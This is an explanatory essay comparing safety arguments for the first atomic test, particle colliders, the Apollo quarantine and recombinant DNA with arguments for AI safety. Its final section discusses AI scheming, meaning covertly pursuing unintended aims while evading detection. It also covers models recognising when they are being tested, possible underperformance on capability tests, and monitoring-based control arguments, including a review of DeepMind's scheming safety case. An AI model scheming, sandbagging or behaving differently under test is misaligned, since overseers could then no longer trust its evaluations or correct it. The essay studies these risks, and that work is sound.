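Far more people than that were dying every week of the Second World War. Someone who believed that the bomb would shorten the war, or that Germany might build one first, could have used this comparison to defend the gamble. But the comparison leaves out everyone born since, and the concern about Germany no longer applied by the time of the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered in May 1945.

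Kent considered several objections to strict limits. One was that experiments have benefits, including discoveries that might one day save many lives. He agreed that this could justify taking a risk, but not calling it negligible. Physicists and officials at CERN and Brookhaven had also discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent thought this was no better than a company excusing the deaths it caused by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

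Kent's stricter limits are hard to reconcile with what Ord and colleagues found. If a safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, it can meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10⁻¹². No calculation of the main risk can establish that. Anyone who claims to meet Kent's limits is relying mostly on a judgement that the feared event is extremely implausible to begin with.

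### Posner's cost-benefit approach

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wanted to weigh these risks against the benefits in monetary terms. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004) he argued that even rough guesses at the probabilities were useful, because people struggle to think about very small ones. According to The Harvard Crimson, by his reasoning RHIC had a one in 10 million chance of killing 6 billion people within a decade, or 60 expected deaths a year. He valued the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion, a figure that a hostile review from the Mises Institute ridiculed.

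On these numbers, the expected loss is $60 million over ten years, much less than the $2 billion that RHIC was costing. But $600 trillion is only $100,000 for each person alive at the time, and American regulators commonly valued a life at several million dollars. At $5 million per life, the expected loss would be $3 billion, more than the cost of the collider.

The probability is no more reliable. One in 10 million lies between the physicists' published limits, but those limits were not estimates of the actual risk. Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist, told The Harvard Crimson that weighing risks against benefits "is only useful if the risk is non-zero". *Are accelerators dangerous?*, a reply to Posner's book, notes that he admitted the probability, the cost of a disaster and the benefits of the research were all difficult to estimate. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) was persuaded by Posner's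 argument for taking such risks more seriously but thought he had developed the general method thinly and applied it unevenly. For colliders, the method mainly shows which numbers the decision depends on, and nobody has reliable values for them.

### Who should judge?

The people who wrote the collider reviews had a stake in the answer. Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC panel, and Posner observed that its members either planned to take part in the experiments or had a deep interest in the results, according to International Business Times. The astronomer Martin Rees, who helped devise the cosmic-ray argument, wrote that the theorists seemed to have aimed to reassure the public. Four of the 2008 LHC review's five authors worked at CERN.

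This doesn't show that the reviews are wrong. The people who wrote them would have died with everyone else in a disaster, and few people outside the field could have done the calculations. The danger is more that people who expect a certain answer check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed this criticism in a June 2008 blog post, *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*. He saw LA-602, the 1946 report on the atmosphere, as the work of scientists who were curious about the answer, wrote for other scientists and pointed out where they were extrapolating. The RHIC review opens with a summary for the general reader and leaves most of the physics to appendices. Yudkowsky called it a work of public relations because, he thought, everyone knew beforehand what it was supposed to conclude. He quoted a 2002 interview in which Robert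 Jaffe, the review's lead author, said that no scientist who understood the physics had ever thought RHIC "posed the slightest threat to anybody".

Yudkowsky worried that scientists would get into the habit of treating the end of the world as a public relations problem, though he was not afraid of colliders himself. He thought the public was partly to blame, since a field that admitted any doubt could lose its funding, and he concluded that scientists could be frank only in a classified report.

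The 1946 report and the RHIC summary differ less clearly than Yudkowsky suggested. The report's abstract gives the conclusion at the start, as the RHIC summary does. Yudkowsky also quoted the report as leaving open a "distinct possibility" of some other kind of burning, but the word in the report is "distant". If Bethe is any guide, the physicists did not start with open minds, since he said he had never believed in the danger.

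Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also wrote in different circumstances, a year after the Trinity test, when no public controversy depended on their answer. One reader of the post suggested that they were free to mention doubts because a military project would be funded anyway. Another pointed out that a secret report can't help society decide which risks to take.

Secrecy also prevents outside critics from examining an analysis. Kent could challenge the RHIC review within months because it was public, while the 1946 report stayed secret for decades. In reply to his readers, Yudkowsky made the more modest claim that a classified analysis is better than none, other things being equal.

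He was probably right about the attitude behind the RHIC review, though. Reviewers who were really looking for danger would probably not have described an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as comfortable.

A safety review can be made more critical without secrecy. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other. They also want others to repeat the calculations independently, as Gregory Breit's group did in 1951 for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Kent wanted society to agree on limits for acceptable risk well before any experiment required them, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. Posner proposed a permanent expert body to inform public debate, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*.

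Full independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. Even Kent, who acted as an unofficial second team for RHIC, had financial support from CERN while he wrote his critique.

Some opponents sued in federal court in 2000 in a last-minute attempt to stop RHIC, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SBU Professor, Historian, Puts “Doomsday” Scenarios in Perspective*. The Environmental Law Institute notes that the federal lawsuits against colliders failed. Eric Johnson, a law professor, argues that American law has a gap. Citizens can sue the government only where it has agreed to be sued. One of the main laws that allow it, the Federal Tort Claims Act, provides only for compensation after the harm, which would be useless if the planet were destroyed. Another, the Administrative Procedure Act, deals mostly with how agencies make rules and settle cases, so judges can easily decline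 to review an experiment. Congress passed both in 1946, before government agencies did much large-scale science. Johnson thinks judges should hear such cases, because agencies are likely to misjudge the risks of their own projects. Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risks*, adds that judges can, without redoing the physics, ask whether the experts had conflicts of interest, whether their institutions put pressure on them and how far the safety case relies on untested assumptions.

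The RHIC review would do badly on the first of these questions, yet its conclusion has held up. A judge could therefore use Johnson's test to justify demanding a second opinion, but not to show that the first was wrong. A second opinion might still have been useful at RHIC. Johnson notes that by 2016 Brookhaven had upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

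## What made these assurances possible, and what was done where theory was missing?

Physicists could reach firm conclusions about the atmosphere and the colliders because the objects involved were simple and well studied. Six conditions helped them, though no single analysis fully met all six. Biologists in the 1960s and 1970s faced similar fears about Moon rocks and altered bacteria, but they met few of these conditions and had to rely on containment, delay and cautious experiments.

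### What the physicists had to work with

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which energy gains and losses to compare because they started from a specific mechanism, the spread of nitrogen fusion through the air, rather than a vague fear of what a bomb might do to the atmosphere.

An analysis can succeed without a detailed mechanism. Jaffe and colleagues had only a rough idea of how vacuum decay might start, with some violent disturbance pushing space into another state, but the cosmic-ray argument needs no more than that. A mechanism can also make an analysis too narrow. In 1974, McNally proposed a chain of secondary reactions that the 1946 report had not worked through.

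The physicists also relied on laws that others had tested under similar conditions. This mattered most for bremsstrahlung in the 1946 report, which included no separate allowance for an error in it. The RHIC reviewers openly stated that they thought it reasonable to assume physics would not suddenly break down in conditions only slightly different from those already explored.

Where the theory was weaker, physicists looked for a natural experiment more intense than the planned one. The RHIC reviewers counted cosmic-ray collisions to assess the risk of vacuum decay, and Giddings and Mangano looked at old stars to assess the risk from stable black holes.

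Earlier laboratory tests could not have replaced the cosmic-ray evidence, because the limit from the AGS searches, one strangelet in 10⁹ collisions, would still have allowed up to 200 strangelets over RHIC's planned programme.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) could not draw on a natural experiment, since nothing in nature was known to have heated the Earth's air to anything like 10 MeV. It also had no measured cross section for nitrogen, but it set an upper limit of 2 barns.

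An upper limit like this helps only if the analyst knows which direction is dangerous. More fusion is always worse, so the largest plausible cross section is the worst case. No extreme value gives the worst case for a strangelet's lifetime, because the lifetimes that the supernova limit does not cover are intermediate.

A conclusion with a wide margin can still hold if the estimates behind it are wrong. Besides their estimate of one negative strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, Jaffe and colleagues cited a thermal model, which treats the collision as a hot source of particles. It gave one positive strangelet of the same size in 2 × 10²⁷ collisions, with negative ones much rarer. The two figures are for strangelets of opposite charge, but even the higher probability would have to be too low by a factor of 10¹⁶ before RHIC could expect to make one.

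The lowest safety factor in the 1946 report, 1.6, offers much less protection. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb later made a larger error, misjudging its yield by more than a factor of two. The energy needed to heat enough air provided a second, much wider margin against igniting the atmosphere.

The last condition, which is easy to overlook in physics because it is so familiar, is that nuclei do not adapt to a test or to the person analysing them. When Alexander Zucker fired nitrogen nuclei at each other in Oak Ridge, he could assume that nuclei in the air would react in the same way at the same energy. The vacuum decay limit relies on the same constancy. If nuclei could change their behaviour in response to earlier collisions, a long record of harmless collisions would be much weaker evidence of safety.

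| Condition | Atmosphere, 1946 | Vacuum decay at RHIC | Strangelets at RHIC | Stable, neutral black holes at the LHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified mechanism | Yes | In outline | Yes | Yes |
| Laws tested under similar conditions | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Upper limit on the unknown quantity | Yes, the cross section | Yes, from our survival | For production, but not for charge or stability | Yes, from growth rates and old stars |
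| Wide margin | For the bomb's energy, but not at 10 MeV | Yes | For production | For growth, but less for stopping in a star |
| More intense natural experiment | No | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Yes |
| Objects that do not adapt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these conditions can replace others. The atmospheric argument had no natural experiment, so it needed well-tested laws. Natural experiments were necessary for the arguments about vacuum decay and black holes because the laws were uncertain. The strangelet argument used some of each, which is one reason it is the hardest to judge. All four arguments were about objects that do not adapt, set an upper limit on at least one important unknown and had a wide margin somewhere. It is hard to see how any of them could have worked without those three features.

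Living things are much harder to analyse this way. A microbe multiplies, so the amount that escapes does not limit the harm, and its descendants can evolve to suit their new surroundings.

### The Apollo quarantine

In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that lunar explorers would bring back organisms deadly enough to destroy life on Earth, as Carter recounts in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001). Two years later, scientists and federal agencies at a conference concluded that they could not rule out life on the Moon, according to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*. They recommended holding returning astronauts in strict quarantine for at least three weeks and examining the rocks behind "absolute biological barriers".

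NASA's staff in Houston argued, with good reason, that material near the lunar surface must be sterile, since the surface has no air and is exposed to intense radiation. In September 1965, officials of the Public Health Service rejected the argument, and their representative said an effective quarantine would be worth it even if it cost $50 million. As far as anyone knows, the Houston staff were right about the Moon, but they could say only that lunar life was very unlikely. They could not calculate how unlikely, and they had no theory that set a limit on what such life might do.

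Earth had already been exposed to lunar material before Apollo, because impacts on the Moon throw rocks into space and some of them land here. Scientists did not identify the first of these lunar meteorites until the early 1980s, too late to inform the Apollo missions. The comparison would have been imperfect anyway, because a meteorite usually spends a long time in space, while the astronauts brought fresh dust home in a warm cabin within days.

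NASA therefore relied on containment, and built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to hold the crews and the samples. Biologists there planned to use 1.2 kilograms of lunar material, about 5 per cent of the expected collection, to look for signs of infection in plants, eggs, tissue cultures and animals, including some animals raised without germs. They had simplified the plan by looking only for infectious organisms rather than for any form of life.

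The quarantine had a large gap before anyone reached Houston. NASA first planned to lift the sealed capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the astronauts inside. In October 1966, planners found that no American carrier had a deck crane rated to lift it in high seas, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the ocean. The committee overseeing the quarantine accepted the change, reasoning that the cabin's air system would filter out any microbes on the way home and that the astronauts could wear isolation suits.

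That reasoning took too little account of the dust the astronauts would carry into the cabin. When the committee raised the problem in April 1968, NASA had already committed to its mission plan, and it settled for having the crew vacuum the cabin on the way back. The committee also objected that the capsule would release air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet. NASA decided that a filter, at 30 pounds, would be too heavy and went ahead without one.

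NASA's rules put human life before the quarantine. If an astronaut had a medical emergency that the laboratory could not handle, staff would take him out of quarantine. This was humane, but it could have meant releasing an astronaut who was gravely ill from a lunar microbe, when keeping him isolated mattered most.

The laboratory was not ready either. In February 1969, outside experts found untrained staff and faulty equipment, and in March a vacuum chamber for opening the samples broke down repeatedly during a rehearsal. The technical staff thought another rehearsal in June went no better, but the temporary director, a senior NASA manager, declared it a success and certified the laboratory. Apollo 11 returned the next month.

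On 1 August a glove in the vacuum system ruptured, and two technicians had to join the quarantine. Four days later a leaking autoclave (a steam steriliser) exposed four more people, according to NASA's history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. During the Apollo 12 quarantine, a cut glove exposed 11 people. Some others fled before the guards arrived to enforce the rules, according to the National Academies' history.

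The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) concludes that the Apollo quarantine "would have to be judged a failure". Any lethal microbes in the samples would have infected the Earth in both the Pacific Ocean and Houston. The council blames a rushed schedule, poor management choices and rivalry between parts of NASA. It adds that many of the laboratory's scientists were sure the Moon was sterile and knew the quarantine had a gap at sea, so they saw little reason to put up with the inconvenience. Many breaches went unreported.

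The two protections were therefore less independent than they looked. The people in this safety system adapted to it, unlike the nuclei in a physics calculation. The quarantine was meant to guard against the scientists being wrong about the Moon, but they were careless about it because they were confident they were right.

In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (2023), the historian Dagomar Degroot contrasts this record with NASA's public assurances that its safeguards were impermeable. He concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed" (quoted in IFLScience).

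The biological tests supported only a modest claim. The laboratory aimed to clear the samples for release within about 30 days, as Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues explain in *Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*. A clean result could show that representative samples had not visibly harmed the species tested in that time. It could not rule out a slower disease or one that attacked other species. The tests also came after the capsule had opened in the Pacific, so they could only indicate afterwards whether opening it had been safe.

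NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because the crew planned to bring back a deep core of lunar soil, which might differ from the surface samples. It dropped the requirement after again finding no sign of organisms. By then, the case for safety rested on the samples already on Earth.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called Berg to object that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes among people. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able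 to do similar experiments.

Nobody knew whether altered bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, pass on their new genes or cause disease. Biologists also disagreed about whether similar gene combinations already occurred in nature. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that they probably did, because gut bacteria had always been exposed to DNA from dead animal cells. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, feared that scientists were about to break down a barrier that evolution had kept between the genes of bacteria and those of higher organisms. The collider physicists could count cosmic-ray collisions, but neither Davis nor Sinsheimer could say how often bacteria had taken up animal genes in nature.

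In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary, but researchers seem to have respected it.

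About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. They admitted that the first estimates of risk would be partly guesswork.

Containment would be biological as well as physical. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed for bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. This had an advantage over the Apollo quarantine, because the bacteria would stay weak even if someone tore a glove or ignored a rule.

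The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to preserve the new DNA outside laboratory conditions. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama developed a strain that needed special nutrients and died in bile. The biologists had no theory that put an upper limit on the danger, so they altered the organism to make it unlikely to survive outside the laboratory and measured how often it did. These measurements did not show how much harm a surviving cell could do.

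NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* at a high-containment laboratory. They designed this as a worst-case test, in which even a slight ability to cause infection should have shown up. The results, published in 1979, showed that mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, though some preparations of the joined DNA did infect mice when injected. Critics argued that the tests had not covered every risk.

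Two findings from 1977 were also reassuring. Specialists in gut infections concluded that the usual laboratory strain, grown in laboratories since the 1920s, was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene usually could not make the protein. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 and relaxed them further in the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

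Nobody has traced an epidemic to the kind of experiment that Berg and his colleagues feared. Like the absence of a lunar plague, this doesn't prove that the precautions worked, because the danger may never have existed. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later decided the alarm was unjustified. Researchers also didn't always follow the rules. In 1977 a team in San Francisco admitted to using a carrier for rat insulin genes before the NIH had certified it, and destroyed the material.

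The biologists still had better grounds for confidence than NASA did. They gathered evidence about the danger itself while the strictest controls were in place, and relaxed them as the results came in. At each stage they could claim only that a particular kind of experiment, in a particular strain and laboratory, was safe enough to try, whereas the RHIC reviewers claimed in advance that a complete programme of collisions was safe.

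The Asilomar participants also considered only accidents, not the deliberate use of the technology to make weapons. Most of them were experts with an interest in seeing the research continue, much like the collider reviewers. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of local residents reviewed them. The board allowed the work to go ahead in early 1977, with some extra safeguards.

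Graded experiments are safe only if the first mistake stays small. Even Curtiss's weakened strain could not guarantee that, because bacteria can pass genes to hardier relatives, so the 1976 guidelines still banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

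## Is there a theory of AI that could support a comparable argument?

Researchers have no theory of AI that could support an argument like those made for the first atomic bomb test and particle colliders. They can accurately predict some overall results of training, but they can't use these to work out what a particular AI system will do or to set an upper limit on the harm it could cause. Developers have instead begun to write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Their evidence comes mostly from testing, which supports narrow claims much better than broad ones.

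### Why AI is harder to analyse than nuclei

A bomb could ignite the air in only one basic way, by starting fusion that spread, and the fusion could spread only if it gained energy faster than it lost it. An AI system might cause a disaster in many ways. Somebody might misuse it, it might make a mistake while running something important, or it might pursue aims that its developers never intended. Researchers can describe some of these routes in detail, but they know of no single condition that every route must satisfy.

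Cosmic rays already produce collisions in nature at energies far above the LHC's, but nobody knows of a natural system that resembles a large AI model and exceeds it in ability. The closest comparison is probably with people. Companies and governments have long employed skilled people, some with bad intentions, and have usually kept them from doing enormous damage. But an AI system works faster than a person, and thousands of copies may share the same fault. Earlier AI models are a poor comparison, because developers build each new one to do things the last one couldn't.

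Unlike nuclei, AI systems can also respond to a test. OpenAI now advises developers to track whether their models recognise when they are being tested, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Users also find new uses for a model, and developers keep adding abilities to it, including some that could make it dangerous.

The physicists also had well-tested laws, an upper limit on the unknown quantities and a wide safety margin. To get these for AI in general, researchers would need a theory of what training produces.

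### What scaling laws predict

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on its training data. Researchers track a language model's error with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text.

The loss falls in a remarkably regular way as models grow. In its simplest form, the scaling law for computing power is

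loss = A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and researchers find the constants A and α by training smaller models. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), a reduction of about 11 per cent. A thousand times as much reduces it by about 29 per cent. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the size of the network.

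These laws let a developer forecast the loss of a large model before training it. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and that no theory can reliably predict α in advance for realistic models. They compare such laws to Kepler's, which described the motion of the planets before Newton explained it. The bremsstrahlung formula in the 1946 report, by contrast, already had a well-tested theory behind it.

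The loss is also an average over a huge amount of text. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a million times, correcting that answer would hardly change the average. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

OpenAI nevertheless wants to use a version of this measure to set safety limits. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is

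perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

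Developers can sometimes foresee the general direction of progress. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist recalls that early results in mid-2023 convinced him the company could scale up the training of models that reason. Three years later, such models were operating computers and carrying out research projects. His forecast was about models' capabilities, which are easier to foresee than their behavior in a particular situation.

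### What learning theory and interpretability can limit

Testing can set a statistical upper limit on a model's failure rate. If testers try n randomly chosen cases and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Physicists applied the same reasoning to vacuum decay, but AI testers have far fewer trials to count. A million tests without a failure give a limit of about three failures per million uses. If people use the model a billion times, that still allows about 3,000 failures. The limit also assumes that real uses resemble the tests and that the model behaves the same way in both.

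Classical learning theory offers stronger guarantees, but mainly for simple learning systems. Modern neural networks learn and generalise better than the theory can explain, so it is missing something important about how these networks work.

Simon and colleagues think a better theory is emerging. They point out that researchers can record every weight at every step of training. The difficulty is that billions of weights interact in complicated ways. AI researchers are in the opposite position to the physicists of 1946, who had never measured nitrogen fusion but understood it well enough to set an upper limit in their report.

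One of the theory's successes concerns sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. Under the simplest training method, a network usually becomes sharper until its sharpness reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It then stays close to that value. To see why this value matters, imagine the loss as a valley with curvature λ. If the network is a distance x from the bottom, the next step moves it to

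new x = (1 − ηλ)x

When the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther up the other side. At a learning rate of 0.1 the threshold is 20, and with a curvature of 30 the distance from the bottom doubles at every step. In a real network, these growing swings push the weights towards a flatter region, so training does not usually diverge.

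This is a precise law with a known mechanism, and experiments have confirmed it. Researchers can also use theory to choose a learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one. Both results describe how training proceeds, but neither implies anything about whether the finished model will follow an instruction or cause harm.

Simon and colleagues also answer several objections to their programme. Some sceptics say that decades of work should have produced a theory by now if one were possible. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have only recently given theorists much to explain, and that other sciences took decades to develop. Other sceptics say that language models are too complicated. The researchers concede that a full theory would be "a heavy lift", but argue that partial theories are already useful. They also point to evidence that different networks represent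 information in similar ways, which would let a single theory cover many of them, but they cite a 2026 finding that this similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

The replies make a good case that a theory is possible. It's less clear that such a theory would support a catastrophe analysis, because the programme focuses more on predicting average behaviour accurately than on setting strict limits on the worst case.

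The analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere could rely on averages, because so many nuclei would have to fuse that a few unusually energetic collisions would make no difference. With AI, a single unusual action might be disastrous, so a theory could predict a model's average behaviour almost perfectly and still fail to predict that action.

Interpretability researchers try to find such cases by looking inside trained networks for the parts that carry out particular tasks. Simon and colleagues describe the field as still "largely a qualitative science". It relies on assumptions that nobody has fully tested, for example that a network represents each concept as a particular direction in its internal activity. Researchers haven't yet agreed on a mathematical definition of the features they are looking for.

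Researchers using interpretability can show that a network contains a dangerous mechanism much more easily than they can show that it contains none. To rule one out, they would need to account for everything in the network that could affect its behaviour, or prove that their search could not have missed anything important. The searches for strangelets had a similar weakness, because failing to find any did not prove that none existed.

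### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems whose safety they can prove. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this approach, called guaranteed safe AI, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable.
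- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure that others can check.

For an AI system that controls a chemical plant, the world model would describe how the valves affect the pressure, and the specification might set a maximum pressure. The verifier would then show that no sequence of commands from the system could raise the pressure above that maximum. This closely resembles the 1946 calculation, which also used a model of the physics to show that a condition for disaster would not be met.

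The chemical plant is an easy case because engineers already understand valves and know what they want to prevent. An AI system that talks to people or does scientific research affects things that nobody has a reliable mathematical model of. Andrew Dickson makes this criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof applies to the symbols in the model, and that nobody can build a complete enough model of something like the human body for the proof to guarantee safety in the real world.

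Supporters can reply that the world model need not be exact. If engineers are unsure how a valve behaves, they can include every plausible behavior in the model, which amounts to assuming the worst case. This works only if they know what the possible behaviors are, and Lord Kelvin's mistake about the Earth's age shows that they may not.

Some safety requirements are also hard to specify. A pressure limit is easy to write down, but "do not harm anyone" would require a mathematical definition of harm. Another problem is that proving things about a very large network is much harder than proving them about ordinary software. Developers might avoid this second problem by having the AI write a simpler program or plan and verifying only that.

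In the terms used by Ord and colleagues, a proof that a computer can check removes most of the risk of a calculation error but leaves the risks in the theory and the model. If each of the three had a one in a thousand chance of failing, a perfect proof would lower the total from about three in a thousand to about two. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising for systems with a limited job in a well-understood setting.

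### Safety cases without a theory

Engineers in other industries often have to show that a system is safe when they can't fully describe it with equations, and they use safety cases to organise the evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI catastrophes. Under its framework, developers define the system and its setting, list the outcomes they must prevent and argue that each is unlikely, first for parts of the system and then for the parts working together.

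Clymer and colleagues grouped the possible arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, developers claim that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, they claim that measures such as monitoring would prevent it from doing so. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that the AI could cause a catastrophe but give evidence that it will behave well. In a deference argument, they rely on trustworthy AI advisers that judge another system to be safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in order as AI became more powerful.

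An inability argument begins with a red team, a group that looks for ways the AI could cause harm. The team designs simpler tasks that the AI would have to master before it could cause that harm. Developers then train the AI specifically to do those tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. Like the 2-barn cross section in 1946, the extra training makes the conditions more favorable to the dangerous outcome than they would be in practice.

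The weak point, as Clymer and colleagues recognise, is that the red team probably won't think of everything. For example, users might later combine the AI with other software that makes it more capable. The red team can't cover what it misses with a worst-case assumption, as the 1946 report did for nitrogen, because nobody knows what the most dangerous strategy would be.

Clymer and colleagues looked at 16 example arguments and gave none of them full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful AI. They thought the more ambitious arguments would need fundamental research advances.

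They also gave 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the period of use. That amounts to one expected death if the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, and 8 million if it would kill all 8 billion people alive today. They recommend much stricter limits for more extreme outcomes, but a developer would find it very hard to show by testing alone that a model met them.

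### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit AI safety cases. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm, a scheming AI would need both to be as good at acting undetected as the most skilled humans and to have situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

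In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, checked the logic and evidence for each claim, and wrote three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, much like the second team that Ord and colleagues had recommended for collider reviews.

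The reviewers found that the argument relied on several theories that DeepMind had not properly justified. The most important was that an AI under ordinary supervision would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind based this on the claim that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. It described the evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

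They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the usual checks and did the damage without anyone needing to hide anything.

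The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than that. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that an AI could repeatedly sabotage a company without anyone noticing. But they undermine the claim that ordinary supervision prevents severe harm, and DeepMind's argument depends on that claim.

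The reviewers judged the test results by how much more likely those results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability always fails a set of tests, while a model with the ability fails half the time because the tests are too narrow. A failure then only doubles the odds that the ability is absent. The survival of old white dwarfs was far stronger evidence against dangerous black holes at the LHC.

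Barrett and colleagues gave no probabilities of their own for Gemini because they thought them too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. DeepMind also had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests.

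DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers also could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They didn't know whether the company had used the case to make a decision or written it as a research exercise. If it was only research, some of their criticism is too harsh, since they judged the case by the standards for a real deployment. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field.

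Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly what a safety case covers, which decision it supports and which observations would make it invalid. They say reviewers should receive a description of the system and everything around it, then list the dangers themselves before reading the developer's list. They also want evidence about how the company develops and supervises its models, because tests of a finished product are never enough in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

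Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have weakened the idea of a safety case by using established engineering terms without the strict methods behind them. In their view, a safety case means little until society has decided how much risk is acceptable. They point to Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death per 10,000 people per year and a much lower target for designers. He thought experts should estimate a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it.

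Their criticism applies to DeepMind's case, which did not define severe harm or set a limit on its probability. It also applies to the RHIC review, which declined to set an acceptable limit. Unlike DeepMind, however, the physicists produced numbers that Kent could compare with a standard.

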